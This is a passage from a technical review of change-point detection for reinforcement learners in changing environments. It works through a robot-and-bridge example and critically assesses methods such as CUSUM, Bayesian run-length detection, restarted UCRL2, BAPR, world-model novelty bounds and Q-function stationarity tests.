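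As a rule of thumb for large samples, each additional free probability adds half the natural logarithm of the number of observations to the allowance for fitting. With 15 free probabilities and 20 observations, the allowance is about 22, three times the threshold that was enough for CUSUM.

### A belief about the run length

A Bayesian detector averages over possible change times and new probabilities instead of picking the best of each. Ryan Adams and David MacKay published the standard version, Bayesian online change-point detection, in 2007. It maintains a probability for every possible run length $r$, the time since the last change point. The user supplies a hazard rate $H$, the chance of a change at any one step, so regimes last $1/H$ steps on average.

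After each observation $x_t$, every run length either grows by one or drops to zero:

$$w_t(r+1) = w_{t-1}(r)\,\pi_r(x_t)\,(1-H), \qquad w_t(0) = \sum_{r} w_{t-1}(r)\,\pi_r(x_t)\,H.$$

The factor $\pi_r(x_t)$ is the probability of the new observation under a model that uses only the last $r$ observations. Dividing the weights $w_t$ by their total turns them into probabilities. For the bridge, if every success rate is equally likely beforehand, the probability of a success under $\pi_r$ is $(k+1)/(r+2)$, where $k$ is the number of successes in the last $r$ crossings.

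Suppose that the robot sets $H = 1/500$, so the prior odds against a change at any particular crossing are 499 to 1. After 200 crossings with 180 successes, a model fitted to the full run assigns a failure a probability of 0.10, and a model that starts afresh assigns it 0.5. The first failure after the change thus favours a fresh start by a factor of almost five. Twelve crossings after the change, with six successes, the new data are 84 times as probable under a fresh start at the change point as under a continuation, but the prior odds still leave the odds at about 6 to 1 for no change. After 20 crossings with 10 successes, the factor is about 1,560, and the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of a change at exactly that point. The possibility that the change happened at a neighbouring crossing adds to the total probability of a change.

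The prior odds act much like the threshold in CUSUM, and the logarithm of 499 is 6.2, close to the 6.91 used there. For a robot that expected regimes of 5,000 crossings, the prior odds against a change would be ten times as high, and overcoming them would take about six more crossings. The designer chooses the hazard rate based on a belief about how often the world changes, but chooses $\alpha$ based on how many false alarms are tolerable. If the hazard rate is wrong, there is no guarantee on false alarms.

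The run-length probabilities also give the learner more information than an alarm would. It can use them to average its predictions over run lengths or to weight old data by age. If it needs an alarm, it has to add a rule, such as acting when the probability of a recent change exceeds one half. Like the generalised test, the method keeps one candidate for every past step, and in practice programmers drop those with negligible weight.

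### Restarting an optimistic learner

Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023), in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, turn the run-length idea into an alarm with proven limits on both errors, and put it inside a model-based learner. Their detector handles any finite number $O$ of next states. In place of run lengths it keeps a set of forecasters, one starting at each time step. A forecaster gives the next observation the probability

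$$\frac{(\text{times that outcome has occurred since it started}) + 1}{(\text{observations since it started}) + O}.$$

Let $r$ be the time of the last restart and $Q_{s:t}$ the probability that a forecaster starting at $s$ gives to the whole sequence from $s$ to $t$. The detector restarts as soon as, for some $s$ between $r$ and $t$,

$$\eta\; Q_{r:s-1}\; Q_{s:t} \;>\; Q_{r:t}.$$

The left side models the data as two regimes with a change at $s$, and the right side models them as one. The factor $\eta$, which is below 1, penalizes the two-regime model for its extra flexibility. Alami and colleagues recommend setting $\eta$ to about one divided by the number of observations since the last restart.

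With this setting, the robot's twelve crossings do not cause a restart, because the two-regime explanation is 84 times as probable as the one-regime explanation, and $84/212$ is less than 1. If successes and failures keep coming in equal numbers, the restart comes at about the sixteenth crossing, when the ratio reaches 373 and the handicap is $1/216$. CUSUM took 14 crossings, but it was given the new probability in advance.

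The false-alarm theorem guarantees that the probability of *any* false alarm during a regime stays below a chosen $\delta$ if $\eta$ is small enough, whereas the CUSUM guarantee limits the rate per crossing. Alami and colleagues also show that no detector with so small a false-alarm probability can have an expected delay much below $\log(1/\delta)$ divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their own detector's delay is of this order in the limit, provided the old regime lasts long enough before the change.

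The recommended $\eta$ does not seem to meet the condition for the first guarantee, the limit on false alarms, although Alami and colleagues state that it satisfies the conditions of both theorems. For the bridge, with 200 old crossings, 16 new ones and $\delta = 0.05$, the condition as printed requires $\eta$ to be below about one ten-millionth, while the recommended value is $1/216$, or about 0.005. With a value that meets the condition, the restart would come after about 50 crossings instead of 16. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the recommended setting may still produce few false alarms in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this at this sample size.

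The detector runs inside UCRL2, a learner that explores by optimism. UCRL2 estimates transition probabilities and average rewards from its counts, with a margin of error for each. Among all decision processes within those margins, it finds one with the highest achievable average reward and follows the best policy for it. If the policy earns less than predicted, the resulting data narrow the margins. The margins shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits, which is only justified if the dynamics stay the same.

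Alami and colleagues attach one detector to each pair of state and action. After every step, the detector for the pair just visited tests the new outcome. If it signals a change, the learner sets the counts for all pairs to zero and restarts UCRL2. The robot would discard the data from its detour trips as well as its crossings, even if the damage were local. But the wide margins after a restart would make it try the routes again.

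The resulting bound on dynamic regret has two parts:

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 34\,D\,O\sqrt{A\,T\,K\log(T/\delta)} \;+\; \text{the sum of the detection delays}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $K$ the number of regimes, $A$ the number of actions and $D$ the diameter, the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another for the worst pair of states. The first part is the reward ordinarily lost while learning each regime from nothing. The second part adds the maximum possible loss, one unit of reward, for every step between a change and its alarm.

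The bound grows with the square root of $T$. Alami and colleagues compare it with the bounds for sliding-window versions of UCRL2, which use only the latest data. Those bounds grow as $T^{2/3}$ or $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, the square-root bound is 1,000 after a million steps, while the others are 10,000 and about 32,000. The square-root bound also doesn't require a limit, set in advance, on how much the dynamics will vary.

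This argument needs caution because the detector's delay is measured in observations of the state-action pair that changed, while the regret bound is stated in learner steps. The two counts match if the robot crosses the bridge on every trip. If the learner visits a pair only once in a hundred steps, sixteen observations take 1,600 steps.

Alami and colleagues tested their detector on small, randomly generated decision processes with random change points, ranging from 4 states and 7 actions to 16 states and 20 actions. The learner with the detector earned more cumulative reward than plain UCRL2, two sliding-window versions and a version that restarts on a fixed schedule and is given the number of changes. Its reward was close to that of an "oracle" that restarted exactly at every change point. Alami and colleagues acknowledge that the detector is biased towards large changes. The processes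 were also small enough to represent in a table, so the results are weak evidence about learners that have to generalise between states.

### Using the belief to set caution

A restart is all or nothing, but the belief about a change is usually uncertain when it matters most. *BAPR* ("Bayesian amnesic piecewise-robust"; Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) proposes a graded response, in which the policy becomes more cautious as a change becomes more likely and less cautious as confidence returns. The motivation is that always preparing for the worst regime wastes reward while nothing is wrong, but a policy tuned to the present regime can fail badly when that regime ends.

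BAPR builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a method without a transition model that trains a policy together with critics, networks that estimate the return of each action. BAPR uses several critics, so that their disagreement can serve as a measure of uncertainty. The change belief sets the caution in four steps:

1. The learner computes a surprise signal from how unusual the latest rewards are and how much the critics disagree compared with before.
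2. This signal updates a probability distribution over run lengths, as in Bayesian online change-point detection.
3. The learner compares the expected run length with its own moving average.
4. A rise above that average makes a coefficient $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ more pessimistic, so that the policy prefers actions whose estimated return holds up under a low estimate.

The third step is odd because Zhang and colleagues say that the expected run length rises after a switch and triggers caution, when it ought to fall. Their proof of fast detection assumes that surprising data favour *shorter* run lengths. They checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but this shows only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, not that the assumptions describe the algorithm.

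Pessimism based on disagreement also has little effect if the estimates agree, as those from the robot's five resampled tables did. Adding even twice their spread to the predicted crossing time gives only 3.5 minutes, so the robot would still cross. Zhang and colleagues expect a change to make the critics disagree sharply, which may be true for a large shift such as different gravity.

BAPR's result on mixing regimes seems to be its most useful mathematical result for other methods. Value estimates normally converge because each update multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$. Zhang and colleagues prove that this still holds when the update averages over several regimes, weighted by the belief in each, as long as the belief stays fixed during the update. If the belief depends on the value estimates, the factor becomes $\gamma + \lambda\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in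 reward between regimes and $\lambda$ reflects how strongly the belief responds to the value estimates. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a product $\lambda\Delta$ of only 0.01 is enough to remove the convergence guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the effect of a switch. If the change alters a single update by at most $\Delta_R$, the correct values move by at most $\Delta_R/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\Delta_R$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. Once the belief has settled on the new regime, the error shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ with each update, down to a floor set by noise and approximation. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it halves in 69 updates. These results are for an idealised version of the algorithm with finitely many states and actions, and Zhang and colleagues offer them only as an intuition for the implemented one.

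The experiments in the October 2026 revision test a different use of a change belief. A simulated robot's motor commands have their signs reversed in one of four known patterns. BAPR maintains a probability for each pattern and corrects its commands for the most likely one. On HalfCheetah, a running body whose motors switched pattern every 250 steps, BAPR's average return over ten training runs was 3,297, compared with 3,422 for the same controller with perfect knowledge of the pattern and 2,287 for plain SAC with the same number of training steps in the environment. The study still failed its preregistered criterion, because BAPR beat SAC in seven of the ten runs and the plan required eight.

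The median time to the first correct identification was three steps. That is very fast, but the learner started with the full set of possible regimes, which CUSUM requires but which is rarely available. It had also trained its identification model beforehand on 178,000 transitions labelled with the true pattern. Even so, it was wrong in 47 percent of the first eight steps after a switch, mostly in the first four, before it had identified the new pattern.

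Two ways of forming the belief were compared on a second task, Reacher, in which a two-joint arm moves to a target. One used only the latest transition and identified the right pattern 51 percent of the time. The other accumulated evidence over time and was right 81 percent of the time, but its return was no better (difference $-0.29$, 95 percent interval $-1.14$ to $0.56$). Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests this is because a wrong sign disturbs a motor in proportion to the size of the command, so an error while the command is near zero does almost no harm. The right sign is also hardest to identify at such moments, because reversing a command of zero does not change the data.

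## What to monitor when the model is itself still learning

The tests in the last section compare new data with old dynamics that the learner knows or can estimate from simple counts. A learner with a neural transition model can compare new data only with the model it is still training. The obvious signal to monitor is the model's prediction error, usually the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the robot's model correctly estimates $p$ for the bridge as 0.9, its log loss averages 0.33 per crossing. If $p$ falls to 0.5 while the model still predicts 0.9, the average rises to 1.20.

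A CUSUM on this loss would detect the change, but the usual threshold calculations assume that the readings are independent and come from one fixed distribution until the change point, and neither is true of the loss while the model is still training.

### How learning upsets the test

The loss falls as the model improves. Suppose the robot's model started with an estimate of 0.5 for $p$, giving a log loss of 0.69, and the designer used that loss as the baseline. Once the model has learned the true value of 0.9, the average loss is 0.33. If $p$ then dropped to 0.7, the loss would more than double to 0.76, but that is only 0.07 above the baseline. A falling loss therefore makes a test that counts only rises miss changes, and causes false alarms in a test that counts movement in either direction.

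The loss also jumps when the policy reaches unfamiliar states. Successive readings are correlated, because consecutive frames of a walking robot look alike and a model that predicts one badly will probably predict the next badly. Ten high readings in a row may therefore be little more evidence of a change than one, but CUSUM adds up all ten.

Researchers have tried signals besides prediction error, mainly the return and the optimal value function, which gives the expected return of each action if the learner acts optimally afterwards. The table compares them at the fork, assuming that the robot crosses the bridge in the first four cases and that its model was accurate before the event.

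| Event | Log loss per trip | Average return | Optimal value of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.33 → 1.20 | −2.8 → −6 | −2.8 → −6 |
| $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.7 | 0.33 → 0.76 | −2.8 → −4.4 | −2.8 → −4.4 |
| A repair raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.69 → 0.69 | −6 → −2.8 | −6 → −2.8 |
| The bridge gets a one-minute toll | no change | −2.8 → −3.8 | −2.8 → −3.8 |
| The robot tries the detour for the first time | rises | −2.8 → −5 | no change |

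The repair does not show up in the log loss because a model that gives success and failure equal probability has the same loss for either outcome. The first two signals are prone to a false alarm in the last row, where nothing in the environment has changed.

### The world model's training loss

Yang monitors DreamerV3's dynamics loss, which is already computed at every training update. The world model produces two probability distributions over the next compressed state, one before it receives the new observation and one after. The dynamics loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, so it is large when the observation contradicts the prediction. Yang also tried a one-step version of this divergence on new transitions only, but found it too weak and noisy to trigger the alarm reliably.

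The detector takes one reading $L_t$ every 100 frames, with light exponential smoothing, and standardises it:

$$z_t = \frac{L_t - m_t}{s_t}, \qquad S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5).$$

Here $m_t$ and $s_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of a trailing window of 100 readings that lags five readings behind the current one. The second formula is the CUSUM recursion with $z_t - 0.5$ in place of the log-likelihood ratio. The 0.5, called the slack, makes the sum drift down while readings are normal. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds 8, except during the first 60 readings. Because the window moves with the agent's learning, slow changes in the loss become part of the baseline and only a sudden jump stands out.

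Yang tested the detector by doubling gravity in a simulation of a walking body. In three runs with different random seeds, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames (two to ten readings) after the change, and never before it. For the detector to go from zero to past its threshold in two readings, the loss must average more than 4.5 standard deviations above its baseline. Over ten readings, it must average more than 1.3. Such a fast response is a little surprising because the replay buffer held about 150,000 transitions. If the training updates had drawn on it evenly, new transitions would have made up less than one percent of the data behind the loss when the alarm went off.

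How often should this detector raise a false alarm? Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use an approximation by David Siegmund for the mean number of readings to a false alarm. For independent, normally distributed readings with slack $k$ and threshold $h$, it is

$$\frac{e^{2kb} - 2kb - 1}{2k^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166.$$

The 1.166 corrects for the sum moving in jumps. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 8$, $b$ is 9.166 and the result is about 19,100 readings, or 1.9 million frames. The general CUSUM guarantee from the last section, which *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) also derives, is only $e^8$, or about 3,000 readings. The guarantee applies here because Yang's steps are the log-likelihood ratios for normal readings whose mean rises by one standard deviation.

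Neither figure applies to the detector as Yang built it. If every reading appeared twice in a row, each chance rise would count double, which has the same effect as halving the threshold to 4. Siegmund's formula gives 338 steps for that threshold, so with two readings per step, a false alarm would come about every 680 readings instead of every 19,100. Correlation between readings has a similar effect, though not an exact doubling. Smoothing increases the correlation because each smoothed reading contains part of the one before. If the learner smooths before it standardises, dividing by the smaller standard deviation restores the spread of the readings but leaves the correlation in place.

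The moving baseline adds its own error. Even with independent readings, the mean of 100 of them is typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the baseline is too low by that much, the effective slack is 0.4, and the mean time to a false alarm drops to about 4,800 readings for as long as the error lasts. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) is part of a statistical literature on CUSUM for correlated readings, but it is simpler to run the detector for a long time in an environment known not to change and set the threshold from the alarms it raises. Yang lists calibration to a target false-alarm rate as future work.

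The three runs without an early alarm give little information about the true false-alarm rate. If they followed the same schedule as Yang's other experiments, each had 40,000 frames before the change, or about 340 readings after the warm-up. A detector that raised a false alarm every 1,000 readings on average would still have had about a one-in-three chance of raising none in the three runs. All three runs also started from the same trained agent, and Yang states that the detector assumes a model that has roughly converged. It handles slow drift late in training, but Yang did not test it early in training, when the loss changes fastest.

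A moving baseline can also absorb the change it is used to detect. Leaving noise aside, a jump of 0.8 standard deviations would raise the sum only to about 7 before enough new readings entered the window to bring it down again. If the loss climbs steadily by less than one standard deviation per 110 readings, or 11,000 frames, the sum never builds up, and wear in a motor could easily raise the loss that slowly.

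### A threshold supplied by the model

In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023, presented at the ICML conference in 2025), Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues try to avoid choosing a threshold. They argue that choosing one requires some idea of how large the change will be, which a learner does not have when the change is unforeseeable. Their method instead compares the surprise at each new transition with a limit that the world model provides.

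Let $h_t$ be the model's summary of the history, $x_t$ the new image and $z_t$ the compressed state. Let $h_0$ be an empty history, which the researchers feed to the model to see how well it does without one. The method raises an alarm whenever the following inequality fails:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)\right] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}\left[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0,x_t)\right].$$

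The left side is the divergence that Yang calls the dynamics loss, computed here on the newest transition. All three terms measure how far the model's state estimate shifts when some of its information is hidden. Equivalently, the shift from hiding the image plus the shift from hiding the history must not exceed the shift from hiding both. In familiar conditions, the model predicts the state well from the history alone, so the left side is small. After a change, it predicts the wrong state from the history, and the left side grows. If the image is also unlike anything in training, the model interprets it badly without the history, and the right side shrinks. The right side can even become negative, which always triggers the alarm because the left side is a divergence and cannot be negative.

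Zollicoffer and colleagues derive the inequality only for an idealised model whose training has driven the left side to zero and which represents the true probabilities exactly. Early in training, the inequality fails almost everywhere, so the method flags almost everything as new. In their experiments, the researchers fully trained each agent before the change and did not train it afterwards.

The method also tests each transition separately instead of accumulating evidence. Suppose a world model of the sound bridge assigns success a probability of 0.9 given the history and 0.5 given no information, and assigns the actual outcome a probability of 0.95 given the image alone. The right side is then $\log 2 - 0.05 = 0.64$. The left side is 0.11 for a success but 2.30 for a failure. Every failure, about one crossing in ten, would raise an alarm even though nothing had changed. The approach suits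 environments where the same action nearly always has the same result, such as many video games and simulated robots.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested DreamerV2 agents on small grid puzzles, four Atari games and several simulated bodies, with 300 episodes for each change. They compared their bound with two methods that need tuning. RIQN trains an ensemble of predictors and runs a CUSUM on the errors for each observed feature. PP-MARE compares the images that the world model reconstructs before and after it receives the new observation. The bound's false-positive rate was at most 1 percent in every unchanged environment, compared with 17 to 43 percent for RIQN on the Atari games. If the rate applies to single steps, 1 percent still allows up to one false alarm every 100 steps, which would be a lot for an alarm that interrupts a robot.

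The bound's average detection delay was less than one step on nine of the twelve Atari changes. Several of these were visible changes, such as cars that changed colour or disappeared. Changes in the physics were harder to detect. When gravity changed in the game SeaQuest, the bound took 46 steps on average to detect the change, compared with 24 for PP-MARE and 157 for RIQN. It took 90 to 113 steps to detect altered damping on a running four-legged body. Its scores in this case barely separated changed from unchanged conditions, with an AUC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On two-legged walking with altered friction, the delays were 6 and 17 steps and the AUC was at least 0.96.

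These results help explain why Yang found one-step surprise too weak. When a car vanishes, the prediction is completely wrong in a single frame. A heavier body makes each one-step prediction only slightly wrong, and the change becomes clear once the errors are summed over many steps. For the dynamics changes that matter to a robot, I expect an accumulated loss to work better than a step-by-step test, though it requires calibrating a threshold.

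Zollicoffer and colleagues also measured how unfamiliar states mislead the detector. In one grid puzzle, the agent always went from left to right through a door and never learned what the back of the door looked like. The researchers then disabled the goal and counted only transitions that involved this fake goal as truly new. The bound was right 49 percent of the time, and the transition it most often flagged first was the view through the door from the unfamiliar side. When they trained an agent from both sides of the map, using the same world model design and the same test, accuracy rose to 91 percent, so the agent's earlier exploration accounted for most of the errors.

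### Returns

Monitoring returns requires no model. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, monitor the returns of two agents that learn to work together and get the same reward. One agent sees the colour of the goal and sends a message, and the other sees the landmarks and has to move to the right one.

Their detector processes the return of each episode in three stages. It averages the last eight returns, then computes a running variance from the squared difference between successive averages, with a weight of two-thirds on the newest. Finally, it compares the latest ten variance values with a sample of earlier ones by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic $D$ is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. An alarm requires

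$$D > \sqrt{\frac{-\ln \alpha}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{8.52}{10}} = 0.92,$$

with $\alpha = 0.0002$ and $m = 10$. As $D$ cannot exceed 1, the recent and the earlier values must barely overlap.

Training lasted 40,000 episodes, and the change came at episode 20,000. In one scenario the landmarks changed colour, and in the other the reward moved to a different landmark. Neither change affects how actions move the agents, so the experiments show how returns respond to changes in observations and rewards, but give only indirect evidence about changes in dynamics. The next table gives averages over three runs for each scenario, with delays measured in episodes.

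| Detector | Scenario | Delay | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | Reward | 251 | 10.7 |
| Full detector | Colour | 262 | 8.3 |
| Without the variance stage | Reward | 104 | 298 |
| Without the variance stage | Colour | 52 | 300 |
| Raw returns | Reward | 18,424 (one run; two missed) | 0 |
| Raw returns | Colour | 4,178 (one run; two missed) | 0.3 |

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva describe the version without the variance stage as faster but unstable, but its apparent speed may be due to chance. An alarm that goes off 300 times in 20,000 episodes goes off about every 67 episodes, so one would follow the change within roughly that time by chance alone, and the measured delays were 104 and 52 episodes. The full detector's delays of about 250 episodes are less likely to be due to chance, because its false alarms came much further apart, about every 1,900 to 2,400 episodes.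 Still, it raised eight to eleven false alarms before each real one, and about as many again afterwards.

In this comparison, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is designed for independent data, raised almost no false alarms on raw returns but about 300 on eight-episode averages. This is because neighbouring averages share seven of their eight returns and tend to be high or low together. The agents' learning presumably contributed, but it was present in the raw returns too.

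The detector's performance depends heavily on its settings. In the colour scenario, averaging over ten returns instead of eight increased the delay from 262 to 1,100 episodes without reducing the false alarms before the change. Putting all the weight on the newest difference made the detector miss the change in all three runs. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva chose the final settings using the same runs they report for this scenario, so a new task would probably require new tuning.

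Zollicoffer and colleagues reject reward-based detection for a different reason. In dangerous settings, the reward may fall only when it is too late to recover. A fall in return is also hard to use for deciding which data to keep, because it could equally come from the toll, which leaves the data from old crossings valid.

### The optimal value function

In *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022; final version in the *Annals of Statistics*, 2025), Li, Shi and colleagues look for changes in the optimal value function, or optimal Q-function, $Q^{\mathrm{opt}}(a,s)$, for action $a$ in state $s$. Their test uses stored data from several parallel trajectories. In their main application, there is one trajectory for each person in a health study.

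The optimal Q-function depends on the dynamics and the rewards, but not on the policy that collected the data or the states it visited. In principle, changes in the learner's behaviour therefore don't affect the test, though they cause false alarms in the other methods. The test also doesn't respond to changes in the dynamics that leave every value the same, for instance if failed crossings now ended on the left bank instead of the right but caused the same delay. It can still detect a change that leaves the best action the same. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 at the bridge would count because it lowers the value of crossing by 1.6 minutes, even though the robot should still cross.

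For each candidate time $u$ between the start $T_0$ and the end $T$ of the data, the method estimates one Q-function from the data before $u$ and another from the data after it. The main test statistic is

$$\max_{u}\; \sqrt{\frac{(u-T_0)(T-u)}{(T-T_0)^2}}\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i,t}\left|\hat Q_{[T_0,u]}(A_{i,t},S_{i,t}) - \hat Q_{[u,T]}(A_{i,t},S_{i,t})\right|,$$

where $N$ is the number of trajectories and $A_{i,t}$ and $S_{i,t}$ are the action and state of trajectory $i$ at time $t$. The sum averages the difference between the two Q-functions over the recorded states and actions. The square root is largest in the middle and gives less weight to candidates near the ends, where one of the estimates rests on few data. Li and colleagues also leave out the first and last tenth of the period altogether in their simulations.

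If the bridge weakened halfway through the data and the robot always crossed it, the difference would be 3.2 minutes and, without estimation error, the statistic at that time would be 1.6. If the robot crossed on only half its trips, the statistic would be 0.8, because the value of the detour did not change. Two alternatives use the largest difference for any state and action instead of the average. One divides each difference by its standard error so that poorly estimated values do not dominate.

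Li and colleagues estimate how large the statistic would get by chance by multiplying the errors of the fitted Q-functions by random normal numbers and recomputing the statistic. They repeat this 2,000 times in the simulations. The p-value is the share of recomputed values that exceed the original statistic. The proof that this works assumes that the best action beats the second best by at least a fixed margin in every state. At the fork, this condition fails near the break-even point.

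The test checks whether something changed during a period. To locate the most recent change, the method applies the test to the last few time points, then to progressively longer stretches ending at the same moment. At the first significant result, it learns a policy from only the previous, shorter stretch. If no result is significant, it uses all the data.

The first simulations used 25 or 100 trajectories of 100 time points, with a single change at time 50 in either the rewards or the transitions. The tests kept false positives near the intended 5 percent, and the estimated change points clustered around 50. Gradual changes were harder to detect than abrupt ones. In a second set, modelled on the health study, the test produced too many false positives when the stretch of data being tested began exactly at the change point. Just after a change, the states still differ from those the new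 regime eventually settles into, so the start of the new regime can look like a separate regime. The estimates clustered five time points late, which discarded some usable data but did not let stale data in.

Li and colleagues then let 200 simulated subjects continue to time 300, with a new change every 50 time points on average. Every 25 points, they used the method to test for a change and update the policy. They compared it with policies learned from all the data ("overall"), from the data after a randomly chosen time ("random") and from the data after the true change point ("oracle"). When actions had a strong effect, the method obtained much more reward than the overall policy, beat the random one in every scenario and came close to the oracle. It also did at least as well as a method that gives older data less weight. The comparison with the random policy matters most, because it shows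 that the gain came from finding the right time and not merely from discarding old data. The margin over the overall policy is less informative, because each change reversed the effect of the actions and so made old data very misleading.

The real data came from the 2018 Intern Health Study, which randomized each week whether junior doctors got phone app messages encouraging them to be active. Li and colleagues learned policies for sending messages from the first 22 weeks and used the last four to estimate how many steps a day each policy would achieve. For 141 doctors in emergency medicine, the test detected a change, and the policy learned only from data from after the change had an estimated daily step count about 130 to 170 higher than the policy learned from all the data. For 125 doctors in family practice, the test detected no change, and the two policies were identical.

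For 211 doctors in paediatrics, the test also found a change, but the policy learned from all the data did better, by about 40 to 110 steps a day. The p-values fell and then rose again as the stretch of data grew longer. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign of two changes, the second of which roughly restored the original dynamics. The method had kept about five weeks of data and discarded earlier weeks that were valid again.

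## Changes that the learner's own behaviour hides

After the bridge weakened, the robot switched to the detour and has taken it on every trip since. Now somebody repairs the bridge, $p$ returns to 0.9, and every detour wastes 2.2 minutes. But the detour still takes 5 minutes, as the model predicts, and the robot has no new bridge crossings to compare with the old ones, so no test can detect the repair from these data.

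The original damage was easier to notice because it affected the route the learner was using. A learner that always takes its best-known action gets evidence when that action becomes worse, but none when an action it has abandoned becomes better. To find such improvements, it has to take actions it believes are worse, which reduces its reward.

### How often to try the bridge

Suppose the robot probes the bridge by crossing it once in 20 trips, and runs a CUSUM to detect a rise in the success rate from 0.5 to 0.9. At the earlier threshold of 6.91, set for one false alarm per 1,000 crossings, the alarm comes about 19 crossings after the repair. Those crossings are spread over 375 trips, and the detours in between waste about 13 hours. Before the repair, each probe takes a minute longer than the detour, so probing adds an average of 0.05 minutes per trip.

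If the robot probes on a fraction $q$ of its trips and the repair comes after $T$ trips, the total loss in minutes is about

$$qT + 41.3\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right).$$

The first term is the time lost by probing a bad bridge. The second is the time lost between the repair and the alarm. The figure 41.3 is the 18.8 crossings needed times 2.2 minutes per crossing. The table gives the minutes lost when the repair comes after 10,000 trips.

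| One probe in | Loss before the repair | Trips from repair to alarm | Loss after the repair | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trips | 2,000 | 94 | 165 | 2,165 |
| 16 trips | 625 | 300 | 619 | 1,244 |
| 20 trips | 500 | 375 | 784 | 1,284 |
| 100 trips | 100 | 1,877 | 4,088 | 4,188 |

The loss is smallest at $q = \sqrt{41.3/T}$, which is one trip in five if the repair comes after 1,000 trips, one in 16 after 10,000 and one in 49 after 100,000. The robot does not know $T$, but the loss is linear in $T$, so an estimate of the average $T$ is enough. The estimate can be rough, because probing at twice or half the best rate increases the loss by only about a quarter. Probing is worthwhile only if the robot will make enough trips after the repair, which means more than about 565 when $T$ is 10,000.

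The threshold of 6.91 is probably too strict for this purpose. After a false alarm, the robot returns to a bad bridge and crosses it on every trip, so a CUSUM for a drop corrects the mistake after about 14 crossings, and the robot loses 14 minutes. Allowing one false alarm per 100 crossings shortens the delay from 375 trips to 250 and saves about 260 minutes. Over 10,000 trips, the extra false alarms add at most about an hour of travel.

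### A bonus for neglected actions

Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* modifies Dyna-Q to retry actions it has not taken recently. The new version, Dyna-Q+, counts the time steps $n(s,a)$ since it last took action $a$ in state $s$, and adds a bonus of $\epsilon\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ to the reward whenever it updates the value of that action. Planning updates from the model also include the bonus, so it spreads back to earlier states, and the learner will travel a long way to try a neglected action.

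At the fork, the bridge looks one minute worse than the detour, so the robot tries it when the bonus reaches one minute. With $\epsilon = 0.224$, this happens once in 20 trips. If every crossing failed, the bridge would look five minutes worse and the bonus would take 25 times as long to close the gap, so the robot would try it once in 500 trips. The worse an action looks, the less total time the robot loses to testing it.

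Sutton compared Dyna-Q+ with Dyna-Q, which lacks the bonus, and Dyna-AHC, an older design, in two small mazes. All three made ten updates from the model for each real step. In the blocking maze, a short path to the goal closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened. Both versions of Dyna-Q reliably found the new path after about 800 steps, while Dyna-AHC collected almost no more reward. In the shortcut maze, the learners had 3,000 steps to learn a long path, which stayed open when a shorter one was added. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shorter path.

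The blocked path corresponds to the weakened bridge and the shortcut to the repair. A learner without the bonus recovered from the blocked path because its usual route stopped working, but nothing prompted it to look for the shortcut. Because of the bonus, Dyna-Q+ earned reward slightly more slowly than the others before the shortcut opened, and Sutton expected it to do worse in the long run if the world never changed. He suggested learning $\epsilon$ from how variable the environment is.

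The problem is easier in the mazes than at the bridge. In a maze, an action always has the same result until the maze changes, so one step through the new opening is enough to correct the model. At the bridge, one successful crossing is only weak evidence about whether $p$ is 0.5 or 0.9. The bonus determines when the robot looks, but the robot still needs a test or a way of discounting old crossings to interpret the results. The number of probes also grows with the size of the environment. If a map has 1,000 side roads and each earns a visit every 500 trips, the robot would make an average of two probes per trip.

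Bui, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the exploration bonus of a Q-learning method in response to shifts in the dynamics, which they detect by estimating how probable each observed transition is. They prove that an "oracle" version has a better regret bound than the unmodified method, and report lower regret in experiments that include allocating COVID-19 patients to hospitals. But the method can only detect changes in transitions that the learner makes. A learner taking the detour would observe nothing improbable, so its first crossing after the repair would have to come from ordinary exploration.

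### Trading reward for information

The delay formula for CUSUM divides the threshold by the average evidence per observation, and the learner's actions can affect that average. In *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, Banerjee, Liu and How (2016) define the information number $I_\pi$ of a policy $\pi$ as the long-run average of the log-likelihood ratio per step after the change. For the repaired bridge, $I_\pi$ is 0 if the robot always takes the detour, 0.018 if it crosses once in 20 trips and 0.368 if it always crosses. The policy with the highest reward may have a very low information number, which Banerjee and colleagues call the reward-detection trade-off.

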